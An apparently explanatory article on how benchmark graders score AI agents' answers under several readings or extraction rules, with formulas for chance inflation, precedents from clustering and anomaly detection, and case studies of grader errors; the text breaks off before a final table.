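# Scoring AI agents under several readings of the same answer

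## One answer, several possible readings

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, collections of tasks with known answers, and software does most of the scoring. Some of that scoring requires interpretation, because the same few characters can stand for different answers.

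Take a task that asks for the position of a marked square in a grid. The agent reports (3, 5). The answer key, which is the benchmark's list of correct answers, has (5, 3). Some people write the row first and others the column, and programmers often count from 0 where most people count from 1. Suppose the key puts the row first and counts from 1. The agent's output then has four possible meanings:

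| How the agent may have written (3, 5) | Square it points to | Matches the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Row first, counting from 1 | Row 3, column 5 | No |
| Row first, counting from 0 | Row 4, column 6 | No |
| Column first, counting from 1 | Row 5, column 3 | Yes |
| Column first, counting from 0 | Row 6, column 4 | No |

Whether the agent deserves credit depends on which square it meant, and the output does not show that. An agent that found the right square and wrote the column first did the work correctly. An agent that meant row 3, column 5 found the wrong square, perhaps by confusing the two axes, which may be the mistake the task is meant to catch. A grader that allows all four meanings passes both agents. It also accepts four outputs for this square, (5, 3), (4, 2), (3, 5) and (2, 4), while a grader that requires the key's format accepts only one.

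### From an output to a pass or a fail

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of what the agent did. The grader can be an ordinary program, another language model or a person. The agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs the loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. (Anthropic's "evaluation harness" is separate software that runs the whole test.) Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) count parsers, the code that extracts structured data from the model's text, as part of the harness. They argue that a gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect how well each model suits the harness or the evaluator's conventions, rather than ability.

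A program that grades short answers usually extracts a piece of the output, normalises it and compares it with the key. Xin (2026) describes these three steps in *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four checkers for mathematical answers.

An agent's output can run to pages, so scoring it requires a rule for extracting the final answer. A crude rule takes the last number in the text. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, show how this fails with LAMBDA, a data-analysis agent that tends to end its output with numbered suggestions for next steps. The rule then often picks the number of a suggestion.

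Normalisation removes differences that should not affect the score, such as spacing or wording. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell the order of two events from a series of images. The allowed labels are A, B and UNCLEAR, and the grader converts "A before B" and "A precedes B" to A.

A checker may require an exact match or allow some tolerance. One of Xin's four checkers accepted any number within one part in ten thousand of the key. This tolerance is sensible for measurements, but it also led the checker to accept 10,001 when the key was 10,000. Among the answers it could judge, it accepted every off-by-one error when the key was 10,000 or more and none when the key was smaller.

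That last mistake is a false accept: the grader passes a wrong answer. A false reject is the opposite, where the grader fails a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use the statisticians' names, false positive and false negative, and define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

- false accept rate = P(pass | the answer is wrong)
- false reject rate = P(fail | the answer is correct)

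Both definitions depend on what "correct" means, which Gupta and Joshi point out is a choice. If the test is supposed to measure valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false accept too. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) use cognitive science's distinction between performance, the observed score, and competence, the general ability that the score is supposed to indicate. In one of their puzzles, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave a rule about the second smallest of the rarest values, which happened to produce the correct output.

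### Notation, convention and ambiguity

Whether to accept an answer in an unexpected form depends on why the form was unexpected. People tend to treat three different situations as the same.

The most harmless case is equivalent notation, such as 0.5 and 50%. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which the answer key has "f(x) = 2 x" and the model's answer is "f(x)=2x". Anyone who knows the notation can see that the two are equal without asking what the writer meant. A bug-free grader can treat such pairs as equal without accepting any wrong answers.

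A convention is a choice about how to express an answer that does not change what the answer says: units, sign, index origin, axis order, rounding, or layout. A writer who thinks in percentages may write "50" to mean one half, while everyone else reads it as fifty. If the instructions name the convention, the grader can hold the agent to it. Otherwise, someone has to supply a reading, which is one way of interpreting the output or the task it answers, before the output can be compared with the key. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes this problem in models that had to draw boxes around regions of an image. Some models gave the corners in pixels and others on a fixed scale unrelated to the image's size. When the evaluators read everything as pixels, the overlap with the true boxes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.01 for almost every model. The task looked impossible, but much of the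 failure came from how the evaluators read the coordinates.

Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. Zheng and Hsu describe a task where the agent computed a p-value of 0.006 and the answer key had 0.012. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. The agent counted extremes in only one direction, while the key's value included both. The two values answer different questions, and a statistician might reasonably ask either. No rule about format can decide between them, and Zheng and Hsu suggest partial credit for a correct method with a different specification.

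The boundaries between notation, convention and questions with several meanings are not always sharp. Xin treats percent signs and units as part of a checker's "contract", meaning what the checker is meant to handle, and does not count a rejection on those grounds as an error. On 20 answers with a percent sign, one checker accepted all of them and two accepted none, so even writing "50%" can be a matter of convention rather than notation. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, group missing units, missing precision and unclear task scope as "answer format ambiguity". This is convenient for an audit, but it combines unstated conventions with questions that have several meanings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, instead distinguish information that supports several reasonable interpretations from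 information that is missing. They start with a precise request to count the lines of a file, then change it to ask for "a suitable summary" in one version and name the file without saying what the agent should deliver in the other.

For grading, it is useful to separate unstated conventions from ambiguous questions because they need different fixes. One more line in the instructions is enough to state a convention, but an ambiguous question needs to be rewritten or given an answer key with more than one entry.

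### Why evaluators accept more than one reading

Xin gives a small example of the problem that generous grading is meant to solve. Math-Verify, a widely used checker, rejected one half when a full stop followed the fraction, in both configurations Xin tested. A failure like this doesn't measure the agent's mathematical ability.

Rejections of this kind are common. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. These had usually been rejected because they used a different language, layout or notation from the answer key. When rule-based checkers for mathematics accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

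Fairness is another reason to accept several readings. Under Anthropic's guide, two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. A script can fail only because the tests look for it at a file path that nobody mentioned to the agent. If the instructions don't specify a convention, accepting only the key's choice penalizes the agent for the benchmark author's omission, and accepting several readings is an easy fix.

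Relaxing the match between an agent's output and the answer key can let wrong answers pass. Gupta and Joshi find that language models used as graders, which cope with unexpected forms far better than string matching does, lean towards accepting. In one study they cite, on a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Not all model graders lean this way, and a model that misjudges an answer differs from a grader that tries several readings. But both relax the match, so both can pass wrong answers.

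A grader's accepted readings are the readings under which it will count an output as correct. A favourable-reading score gives each output credit under whichever accepted reading suits it best. The stated-convention score gives credit only under the convention stated in the task. In the grid example, if the task required the row first and counting from 1, (3, 5) would fail on the stated-convention score and pass on the favourable-reading score.

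### Who picks the reading, when, and at what level

How much a lenient grader can inflate a score depends on three choices, and two evaluations presented as lenient may differ on all three.

Either the agent or the grader can pick which reading of an answer is scored. If the agent writes "row 5, column 3", it has picked the reading itself without seeing the key, and the grader has nothing left to choose. A grading program, however, has the key when it picks. Zheng and Hsu's "strict" grader collects the candidate numbers from the part of the output most likely to contain the answer, selects the one closest to the key, and passes it if it is within 2%. The key therefore helps determine what counts as the agent's answer. A human check of all 153 tasks in their study found no false accepts. As one safeguard, the software asked the agent for a single number whenever more than three candidates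 remained.

Human reviewers can read the agent's working and judge what it meant, which a string comparison cannot do, but they usually know the answer key too. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician reviewed reference labels for matching patients to clinical trials and called some cases ambiguous. Agreement was 96.9% when every ambiguous case counted as agreement and 81.3% when each counted as half. The paper treats the higher figure as an upper bound and uses the half-credit method for its headline statistic.

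It is safest to settle the accepted readings before seeing any results, because a person who has seen the results knows which choice would raise the score. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing examinations, accepts an answer if it matches any alternative on the official answer list, which the examiners settled before any model was tested. A post hoc scoring change, by contrast, alters the grading rules after someone has read the graded outputs. *EvOrderBench* shows a defensible middle course. One model wrapped its answers in special markers, which the evaluators could only discover by reading its outputs. They wrote a rule for removing the markers before computing any accuracy. They based it on 24 trial outputs with the correct labels hidden, so they could see the form of the answers but not whether they were right.

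If a grader picks one of four readings for a whole test of 100 grid questions, there are four possible gradings. If the grader picks again at every question, there are 4^100, including ones that assume column-first on one question and row-first on the next, though no agent with a settled habit would write that way. *Beyond the Verdict* chose at a level in between, one reading per model. Its evaluators worked out each model's coordinate system and converted that model's boxes accordingly. They did this after seeing the scores collapse, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but a single conversion is very unlikely to fit all of a model's boxes by luck.

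The loosest way to combine readings is to let a grader who can see the key choose one for each item after the agent has answered. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) give an unusually open example in *Theoria*. Their system checks solutions to expert-level questions and either certifies an answer or declines to. Of 105 certified answers, 96 matched the key, for a "strict" precision of 91.4%. Their "favorable" precision was 105 out of 105, because it also credits answers that the graders, which were language models, found defensible despite differing from the key in convention, extraction or interpretation.

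Saldivar and Slivinski then gave the nine disputed answers to a panel of four AI judges. The panel consistently preferred the system's answer in two cases and the key in one, and found the other six ambiguous. The perfect score therefore counts as correct one answer that the panel judged against and six that it could not settle. Two rival methods matched the key on 97 and 98 of their 105 most confident answers, slightly better than the new system. They received no favourable score because they produce no step-by-step record for graders to examine, so the three methods can be compared fairly only on the strict figures.

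The practice has no settled name, which makes it hard to search for. Saldivar and Slivinski write of favourable precision, and the clinical-trial study refers to a lenient convention. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of how the order of training data affects models, uses "convention-agnostic scoring" for crediting the best convention on each problem. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) has a "loose" variant and uses "adequacy lift" for the share of credit that comes from acceptable substitutes, although these substitutes are different decisions, not different ways of writing the same one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists a strict and a flexible scorer for the same test, and warns that nobody can reproduce a printed score exactly without knowing which scorer produced it. The label "strict" can also mislead, since Zheng and Hsu use it for the grader that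 searches for the number nearest the key.

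## How much the best of several readings adds by chance

Each reading a grader accepts gives a wrong answer another chance to match the key. How much this adds to a score depends mainly on how many answers are possible and whether the grader picks a reading for each answer or for the whole test. In the calculations below, a "wrong" answer is one the agent did not work out, even if it matches the key by luck.

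### A new reading for every answer

Suppose a wrong answer has probability p of matching the key under any one reading. Suppose also that the readings are independent, meaning that a failure under one leaves the odds under the others unchanged. The answer then fails under a single reading with probability 1 − p, and under all K readings with probability (1 − p)^K. A grader that credits the best reading fails the answer only in the second case, so a wrong answer passes with probability

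c = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a task has 20 possible answers and the agent picks one at random, p is 0.05. With one reading, 5% of random guesses pass. With eight readings, c is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. Three two-way choices are enough to produce eight readings: the sign, the order of the axes, and whether counting starts at 0 or 1.

Pass@k, a common measure of language models, has the same formula. It allows a model k attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, it scored 100%. Someone guessing at random among 30 values needs only 68 attempts for a 90% chance of guessing correctly. Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fixed proportion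 of its attempts. On five harder sets of problems, the small model solved 14.9% of problems at a threshold of 20%, but 1.1% at a threshold of 80%. The score of the best version with further training fell only from 33.6% to 23.3%.

### One reading for the whole test

Now suppose the grader has to use the same reading for all 100 items of a test. It scores the outputs under each of the eight readings and keeps the highest score. For an agent that only guesses, each of the eight scores averages 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest score averages about 8%, compared with 34% when the grader chooses a reading item by item.

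The difference arises because a grader that picks one reading for all items must also use it on item 4 if it matched item 3 by luck, and there it will usually fail. An item-by-item grader keeps the lucky match on item 3 and tries all eight readings again on item 4. A guesser would gain much from a single choice only by getting many lucky matches under the same reading, which is unlikely across 100 items.

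An approximate upper bound on the expected best score for n items, which treats each score as normally distributed, is

p + √(2 ln K · p(1 − p)/n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.05, K = 8 and n = 100, the bound is 9.4%, a little above the true average. It grows very slowly with the number of readings. With 800 readings it would be only about 13%, while an item-by-item grader with 800 independent readings would pass practically every item. With 8 readings, the bound falls to 6.4% when the test has 1,000 items, while the item-by-item figure stays at 34% however long the test is.

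| Chance of a match under one reading | 2 readings, chosen per item | 4 readings, chosen per item | 8 readings, chosen per item | 8 readings, one choice for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 43.8% | 68.4% | 90.0% | 31% |

The last column follows from an exact formula that Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derived for a related problem. Researchers often try many prompts on the same test items and report the best result, which they then compare with the score of a single random guesser. Yauney and Mimno argue that the fair comparison is with the best of equally many guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right, the best of K guessers averages

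(1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)^K − F(k − 1)^K], summed over k from 1 to n

On a two-way task with 100 items, a single random guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 items, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno compared six language models with random guessers on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of the 255 results that beat a single guesser, 56 did not beat the best of as many guessers as there were prompts.

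A score is meaningless if each answer has only two possible values and the grader can choose the sign convention separately for each item. Suppose each task asks whether a quantity goes up or down, and the grader also accepts answers under the opposite sign convention. Every answer then passes, because an answer that is wrong under one convention is right under the other. The formula for c would give 75%, which is too low because the two readings are not independent. If the grader must choose one sign convention for all 100 items, a guesser averages only about 54%.

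Letting the grader choose one reading for the whole test can still recover credit for an agent that always uses the same convention. If an agent solves 40% of the tasks but always writes its answers in a convention other than the stated one, it would score about 5% under the stated convention, all by chance. Under the reading that fits its answers, it would score 43%, which is the 40% it solved plus 5% of the other 60%. An agent that switches conventions between tasks gains much less, because no single reading fits all its correct answers.

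### What happens to a real agent's score

Most agents fall somewhere between pure guessing and perfect consistency. For example, an agent might solve 40 of 100 tasks and write 28 of those 40 answers (70%) in the stated convention. As before, p is 0.05 and the grader has eight readings.

Under the stated convention, the 28 correct answers in the expected form pass. The other 72, including the 12 correct ones in an unexpected form, each have a 5% chance of matching by accident, which adds 3.6 passes on average. The stated-convention score is therefore about 32%. If the grader picks the best reading for each answer, all 40 correct answers pass, and so do about 20 (34%) of the 60 wrong ones. The favourable-reading score is about 60%.

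The strict score is 8 points below the true 40% because it depends on both whether the agent can solve the task and whether it follows the format. Users who need answers in that format may want to measure both together, but that is different from measuring the ability to solve the task. The lenient score is 20 points too high, and a third of the answers it credits are wrong.

Weak agents gain most, because they have more wrong answers for the grader to rescue. If a is the share of tasks that an agent solves, its favourable-reading score is

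s = a + (1 − a)c

so the gain is (1 − a)c. With c at 34%, the scores change as follows:

| Tasks solved | Favourable-reading score | Share of passes that are luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% | 75% |
| 40% | 60% | 34% |
| 60% | 73% | 18% |

The 20-point gap between the last two agents shrinks to 13 points. In general, a gap between two agents is multiplied by 1 − c. Random variation between tasks doesn't shrink nearly as much, so it takes about twice as many tasks to tell these two agents apart with the same confidence.

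The ranking stays the same on average if c is the same for both agents, but c can differ. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and whose wrong answers pass 10% of the time scores 55%. An agent that solves only 40%, but whose wrong answers pass 34% of the time, scores about 60%. The second agent's wrong answers could pass more often if it tends to give short round numbers that fit many readings.

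### Correcting for chance

Rearranging the equation for s gives an estimate of the share of tasks that the agent really solved:

a = (s − c)/(1 − c)

For the agent above, (0.602 − 0.337)/(1 − 0.337) is 0.40, its true competence. Applying the same correction to the strict score, with p in place of c, gives 28%, the share of tasks the agent both solved and answered in the stated convention.

Benchmark designers already use this correction for ordinary guessing. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand data from industrial robots, includes several answer formats with different chance levels, such as one half for a set of true-or-false statements and one quarter for putting four items in order. A raw score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on the true-or-false statements but twice the chance level on the ordering task. After the correction, guessing averages zero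 on both. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses the same formula to compare tests of whether a model agrees with its own earlier output. Both papers let corrected scores go negative. If negative scores were rounded up to zero, a guesser's average would be above zero, because its unlucky results would no longer offset its lucky ones.

The correction is based on a simple description of the agent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) states it for multiple-choice tests, saying that the model knows the answer to some problems and guesses uniformly on the rest. Applying this description to readings involves three assumptions.

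- Every correct answer passes under at least one accepted reading. If some correct answers still fail, the estimate is too low.
- The evaluator knows c, at least as an average over the agent's wrong answers. Shuffling the answer key among the tasks and scoring the outputs again is a practical way to estimate it.
- Wrong answers match the key only by luck, and not because the agent makes the very mistakes that the readings forgive.

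*FactoryBench* had trouble with the second assumption. Its designers set the tolerance for numerical answers so that a guess spread evenly over a signal's range would earn 25%. On one type of question, which asks how a signal would have continued, a simple baseline scored 37.2% after the correction, though the designers had expected such a method to score about zero. They think this happened because such signals change slowly, so continuing the recent trend often gives an answer within the tolerance. A corrected score of 37.2% corresponds to a raw score of about 53%. If an answer without understanding really scores that much, a model with a raw score of 60% should get a corrected score of 15%, not 47%. The designers left the tolerance alone so that new results would stay comparable with published ones, and printed the baseline's score beside the models' scores.

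The third assumption is the one most likely to fail when a grader accepts several conventions. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and half of its 60 mistakes are lost minus signs. If the grader accepts either sign, those 30 wrong answers all pass, along with about 10 of the other 30. The favourable-reading score is then 80%, and correcting for chance lowers it only to 70%. A calculation based on random guessing can't detect this, because the agent's errors match readings the grader accepts. Someone has to read the agent's working to find out whether it used the opposite sign convention or made a mistake.

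Even when all three assumptions hold, the correction makes the result less precise. On 100 tasks, the score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and dividing by 1 − c raises this to more than 7. The correction can estimate that 20 of the 60 passes were lucky but can't identify which 20, so it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

### Long answers and overlapping readings

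Everything so far depends on p, which falls quickly as answers get longer. If an answer consists of ten numbers and a wrong answer has a 5% chance of matching each one independently, the chance of matching all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion. For small p, c is roughly K times p, so a thousand readings of the whole answer would raise this chance only to about 1 in 10 billion.

However, the grader has to apply a single reading to the whole answer and give credit only if all of it matches. If it can choose among eight readings separately for each of the ten numbers, the chance of a lucky pass rises to about 1 in 50,000, which is still small. If it also gives a tenth of the credit for each matching number, a wrong answer earns 34% on average, the same as on a short question. Long answers also don't protect against systematic mistakes. A table with its rows and columns swapped by mistake gets full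 credit if the grader also tries the transposed table.

The same reasoning affects which tests people choose for pass@k. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of how models can improve their own reasoning, excluded purely multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparison because guessing inflates the results. It kept mathematics problems with open answers and one general reasoning test with a wide enough range of answers.

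Accepted readings also overlap, so a list of readings can accept fewer different answers than its length suggests. In the grid example, a grader that allows either axis order and either starting number accepts four outputs for the square at row 5, column 3. For the square at row 4, column 4, it accepts only two, (4, 4) and (3, 3), because swapping the axes changes nothing. On a 10 by 10 grid, a random pair of numbers from 1 to 10 has a 4% chance of passing for the first square and a 2% chance for the second. Rounding to two decimals and rounding to three overlap even more, since an answer that fails one will nearly always fail the other.

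In general, c lies between p, when all the readings accept the same outputs, and K times p (or 1, if that is smaller), when no two accept the same output. With eight readings and p at 5%, that is anywhere from 5% to 40%. Given a measured value of c, an evaluator can work out how many independent readings would have the same effect:

effective K = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p)

For instance, if wrong answers pass 14% of the time under eight overlapping readings, that is about the rate three independent readings would give. When the possible answers are few enough to list, counting the different outputs the grader would accept is simpler.

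### Matching labels in clustering

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups, but the names of the groups are arbitrary. Gagolewski (2022), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, gives an example with nine items. The reference labels are 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, and the algorithm's labels are 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. Not one label agrees, yet the groups are identical. A fair score has to match the two sets of names first, and the usual way is to try every one-to-one matching and keep the one with the highest accuracy. (An efficient method finds it without trying them all.)

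This favourable reading is chosen once for the whole test, so the gain from luck is limited but not zero. If someone sorts 100 items into two groups by tossing a coin, the best matching gives an accuracy of about 54%, by the same calculation as for the free sign. The number of possible matchings grows quickly, from 24 for four groups to more than 3.6 million for ten. Gagolewski also describes a looser method that pairs each group with whichever group on the other side it overlaps most. Two groups may then end up with the same partner, much as a grader might use one convention on one item and a conflicting one on the next.

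Unequal groups cause a bigger problem. In *Truecluster matching*, Oehlschlägel (2007) imagines an algorithm that picks one of 100 items at random and declares it an outlier. Two runs will almost always pick different outliers, but the best matching still pairs the two groups of 99, so the runs agree on about 98% of the items on average.

One remedy is to avoid matching altogether. The Rand index looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two clusterings agree that the pair belongs together or apart. It needs no group names, but it can still be high by chance: in Oehlschlägel's example it averages 0.96. The adjusted Rand index therefore subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the rest:

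adjusted index = (index − expected index)/(1 − expected index)

This is the same correction as before, and it averages zero on Oehlschlägel's random outliers. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) also reports values close to zero for random groupings, whatever the number of groups.

The adjustment depends on what counts as random. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives different expected values depending on whether a random clustering must keep the group sizes, only the number of groups, or neither. Oehlschlägel objects that items close together in space tend to be grouped together even when the data have no real groups, so the adjusted scores are still too optimistic. Gagolewski prefers to keep the best matching and subtract the score of a perfectly even spread over the groups, because that makes the worst case easier to interpret. Researchers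 still use both kinds of measure. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) reports accuracy after the best matching and checks it with the adjusted Rand index, which involves no matching.

### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

The second precedent comes from anomaly detection, where a lenient scoring rule misled the whole field for several years. Anomaly detectors find unusual stretches in data such as spacecraft readings or server logs. A detector may flag a fault only at its most obvious moment, which is often enough for an engineer. From 2018, many researchers therefore used point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for an entire anomalous stretch if it flags any single point in it.

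If a detector flags each point at random with probability q, it flags at least one point in a stretch of L points with probability 1 − (1 − q)^L. This is the same formula as for c, with each point in the stretch as another chance to match. In a series of 10,000 points with one 500-point anomaly, a detector that flags 1% of all points at random will typically flag 5 points inside the anomaly and 95 outside. The usual score, F1, combines the share of flagged points that are anomalous with the share of anomalous points that are flagged. Here it is about 0.02. After point adjustment, all 500 anomalous points count as flagged, and F1 rises to 0.91.

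*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed in theory and by experiment that random scores could rival the best published detectors under this rule. It proposed crediting the whole stretch only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of it. Lyu (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, and a random detector's score fell from 0.90 to 0.28 with a 20% threshold and to 0.18 with a 50% threshold.

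*LEAP* (2026), which presents a new detector, uses VUS-PR as its main measure and reports the point-adjusted score only for comparison with older work. VUS-PR gives partial credit for detections near an anomaly, with less credit the further away they are. How close a detection must be to count as near is a matter of judgment, so VUS-PR averages the results over a range of cutoff distances. A grader of agents' answers could similarly average over the accepted readings instead of taking the best, although this would penalise a correct answer that fits only one of them.

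Lyu then tested whether the replacements had solved the problem. For each of 250 data series, Lyu generated up to 41 random detections, kept the best, and checked whether its score reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The table gives the share of series where it did, for three of the measures. Affiliation-F1 rewards detections close in time to an anomaly, and VUS-ROC, which is related to VUS-PR, weighs detections against the rate of false alarms.

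| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Typical score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |

None of the replacement metrics is easy to fool with a single random attempt. With 41 attempts, affiliation-F1 does worse than the point-adjusted score it was meant to improve on, which random attempts inflated on about 76% of the series. VUS-PR holds up because anomalies are rare in these data, so random attempts all score close to zero and even the best is poor. On another collection, where anomalies were more common, random attempts could match even VUS-PR on a quarter of the series. Lyu recommends that researchers report the result of a single run or disclose how many attempts they chose from.

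## Identical outputs scored by different extraction rules

The calculations above assume that the grader has the agent's answer, but two extraction rules can pick different answers from the same text. To measure how much the choice of rule affects scores, an evaluator can save a model's outputs and score them several times, changing only the rule.

### Three rules on one set of answers

*Inference for Reasoning Models* describes the cleanest experiment of this kind. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers. Three extraction rules then scored the same saved text.

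| Rule | What it takes as the answer | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | The last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Marker | The number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrase | The number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, or else the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

GSM8K's solutions put "####" before the answer. The marker rule misses correct answers written anywhere else, and some responses continued past the marker and gave their final value later. The last-number rule recovered some of these answers and credited 33 more overall. It extracts the wrong value when a response ends with another number, such as a quantity repeated from the question.

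The phrase rule is the most tailored to the model's wording, yet it did worst. Its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic, so it could take the result of an early step as the answer. When no pattern matches, it uses the last number, as the last-number rule does, so the whole shortfall of 472 answers comes from responses where a pattern matched.

Loosening an extraction rule can lower the score, because the rule selects one number without using the answer key, and a looser pattern has more wrong numbers to match. When a grader instead tries several readings against the key, adding a reading can only raise the score.

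The experiment doesn't show which of the three scores is most accurate, because nobody labelled the responses by hand. The last-number rule may have accepted some wrong answers, and all three rules may have missed some correct ones. In another experiment in the book, the same model scored 92.04% under a strict rule with the same limit on output length, about four points above the marker rule's score here. The book includes neither the raw outputs nor the scoring code, so readers can't determine why the scores differ.

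### Five rules on reasoning models

Extracting an answer is harder when a model reasons at length first. It may discuss every option, switch answers, or write the text of an option instead of its letter. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five extraction rules on five open reasoning models, starting with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question.

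- Strict-match looks for a set phrase such as "Answer: C".
- Flexible-extract takes an option in brackets, such as (C), near the end of the text.
- Answer-is-correct extends strict-match to variants such as "C is the correct answer".
- Last-extract takes the last capital letter from A to D that stands alone.
- Instructed-format adds a request for a particular format to the prompt, then looks for that format.

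The instructed-format rule changes the prompt, so the model writes new text, and the rule's scores reflect the instruction as well as the extraction. The other four rules use the same prompt.

The ranking on MMLU depended on the extraction rule. Under strict-match, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 32-billion and 14-billion versions. Under answer-is-correct, the 14-billion version came first and the 8-billion version third. The two weakest models, both based on DeepSeek's R1, also swapped places.

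On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more options, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 15.3% to 68.4% under the five rules. The widest range was on GSM8K, where Jo and colleagues report four of the rules:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Flexible-extract | 33.3% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
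| Answer-is-correct | 89.6% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Instructed-format (different prompt) | 93.5% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% |

Qwen3-8B ranks last under flexible-extract and first under answer-is-correct. A score of 3.3% on school mathematics is so low that most researchers would look for a bug. The flexible-extract scores are more likely to mislead, because 85.1% for R1-Qwen3-8B looks plausible and is close to that model's score under two other rules. Someone who tested flexible-extract only on that model would have little reason to doubt the rule, and would then badly underestimate all three Qwen3 models.

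Jo and colleagues address this problem by giving the model the question and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and grading the short reply. On MMLU, every model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with this method than with its best extraction rule. They also labelled 300 responses by hand where the two methods disagreed, and the new method matched the human labels far more often.

However, a model that writes the short reply may work on the question further instead of only restating the earlier answer. When Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, wrote the short replies for R1-Llama-8B's reasoning, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, which suggests that Qwen3-8B was partly answering the questions itself. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, but some of the gain could still come from further reasoning.

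They also point out that their method ranks the three Qwen3 models by size, as most people would expect. This is weak evidence that the scores are right. If evaluators choose a scoring method because it gives the expected ranking, they can't use the test to check that expectation.

### When the grader can't find an answer

Every extraction rule sometimes fails to find an answer, so the grader needs a fallback. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Three of them match an unreadable answer to the option with the most similar spelling. Two pick an option at random, and one assumes the answer is "yes". Another uses a language model to extract the answer before trying the nearest spelling, and only one marks unreadable answers wrong.

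The nearest-option fallback has no minimum similarity, so it matches any text to an option. In Hasan and Lwowski's example from MMAD, a test about defects in industrial parts, the question is whether a part is defective, and the options are "Yes" and "No". The model replies, "The object is a nail." The grader matches this reply to "Yes", the correct option, and gives the model full credit.

Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models on 1,670 MMAD questions and scored the saved outputs with different fallbacks. Three models always gave a readable letter, so the choice made no difference to them. It made a large difference to the other two:

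| Model | Unreadable answers | Score if marked wrong | Score with nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2% | 74.1% |

In a sample of 110 unreadable answers to yes-or-no questions, the nearest-option fallback gave credit for 72%, although the models had committed to an option in only 23%. Random guessing would earn credit for about half. The fallback does better because it tends to choose the option that is more often correct, so a correction based on random guessing would be too small here, as it was for *FactoryBench*.

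Hasan and Lwowski had people read 130 of the MMAD responses, without seeing the key or any grader's verdict, to find out what the models had answered. A language model agreed with the human labels on 127 of the 130, and they used it to extend the check to PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with about four options each. The table gives the errors of the nearest-option method. Over-credit means that a response passed although the model hadn't given the correct option, and under-credit means that it failed although the model had.

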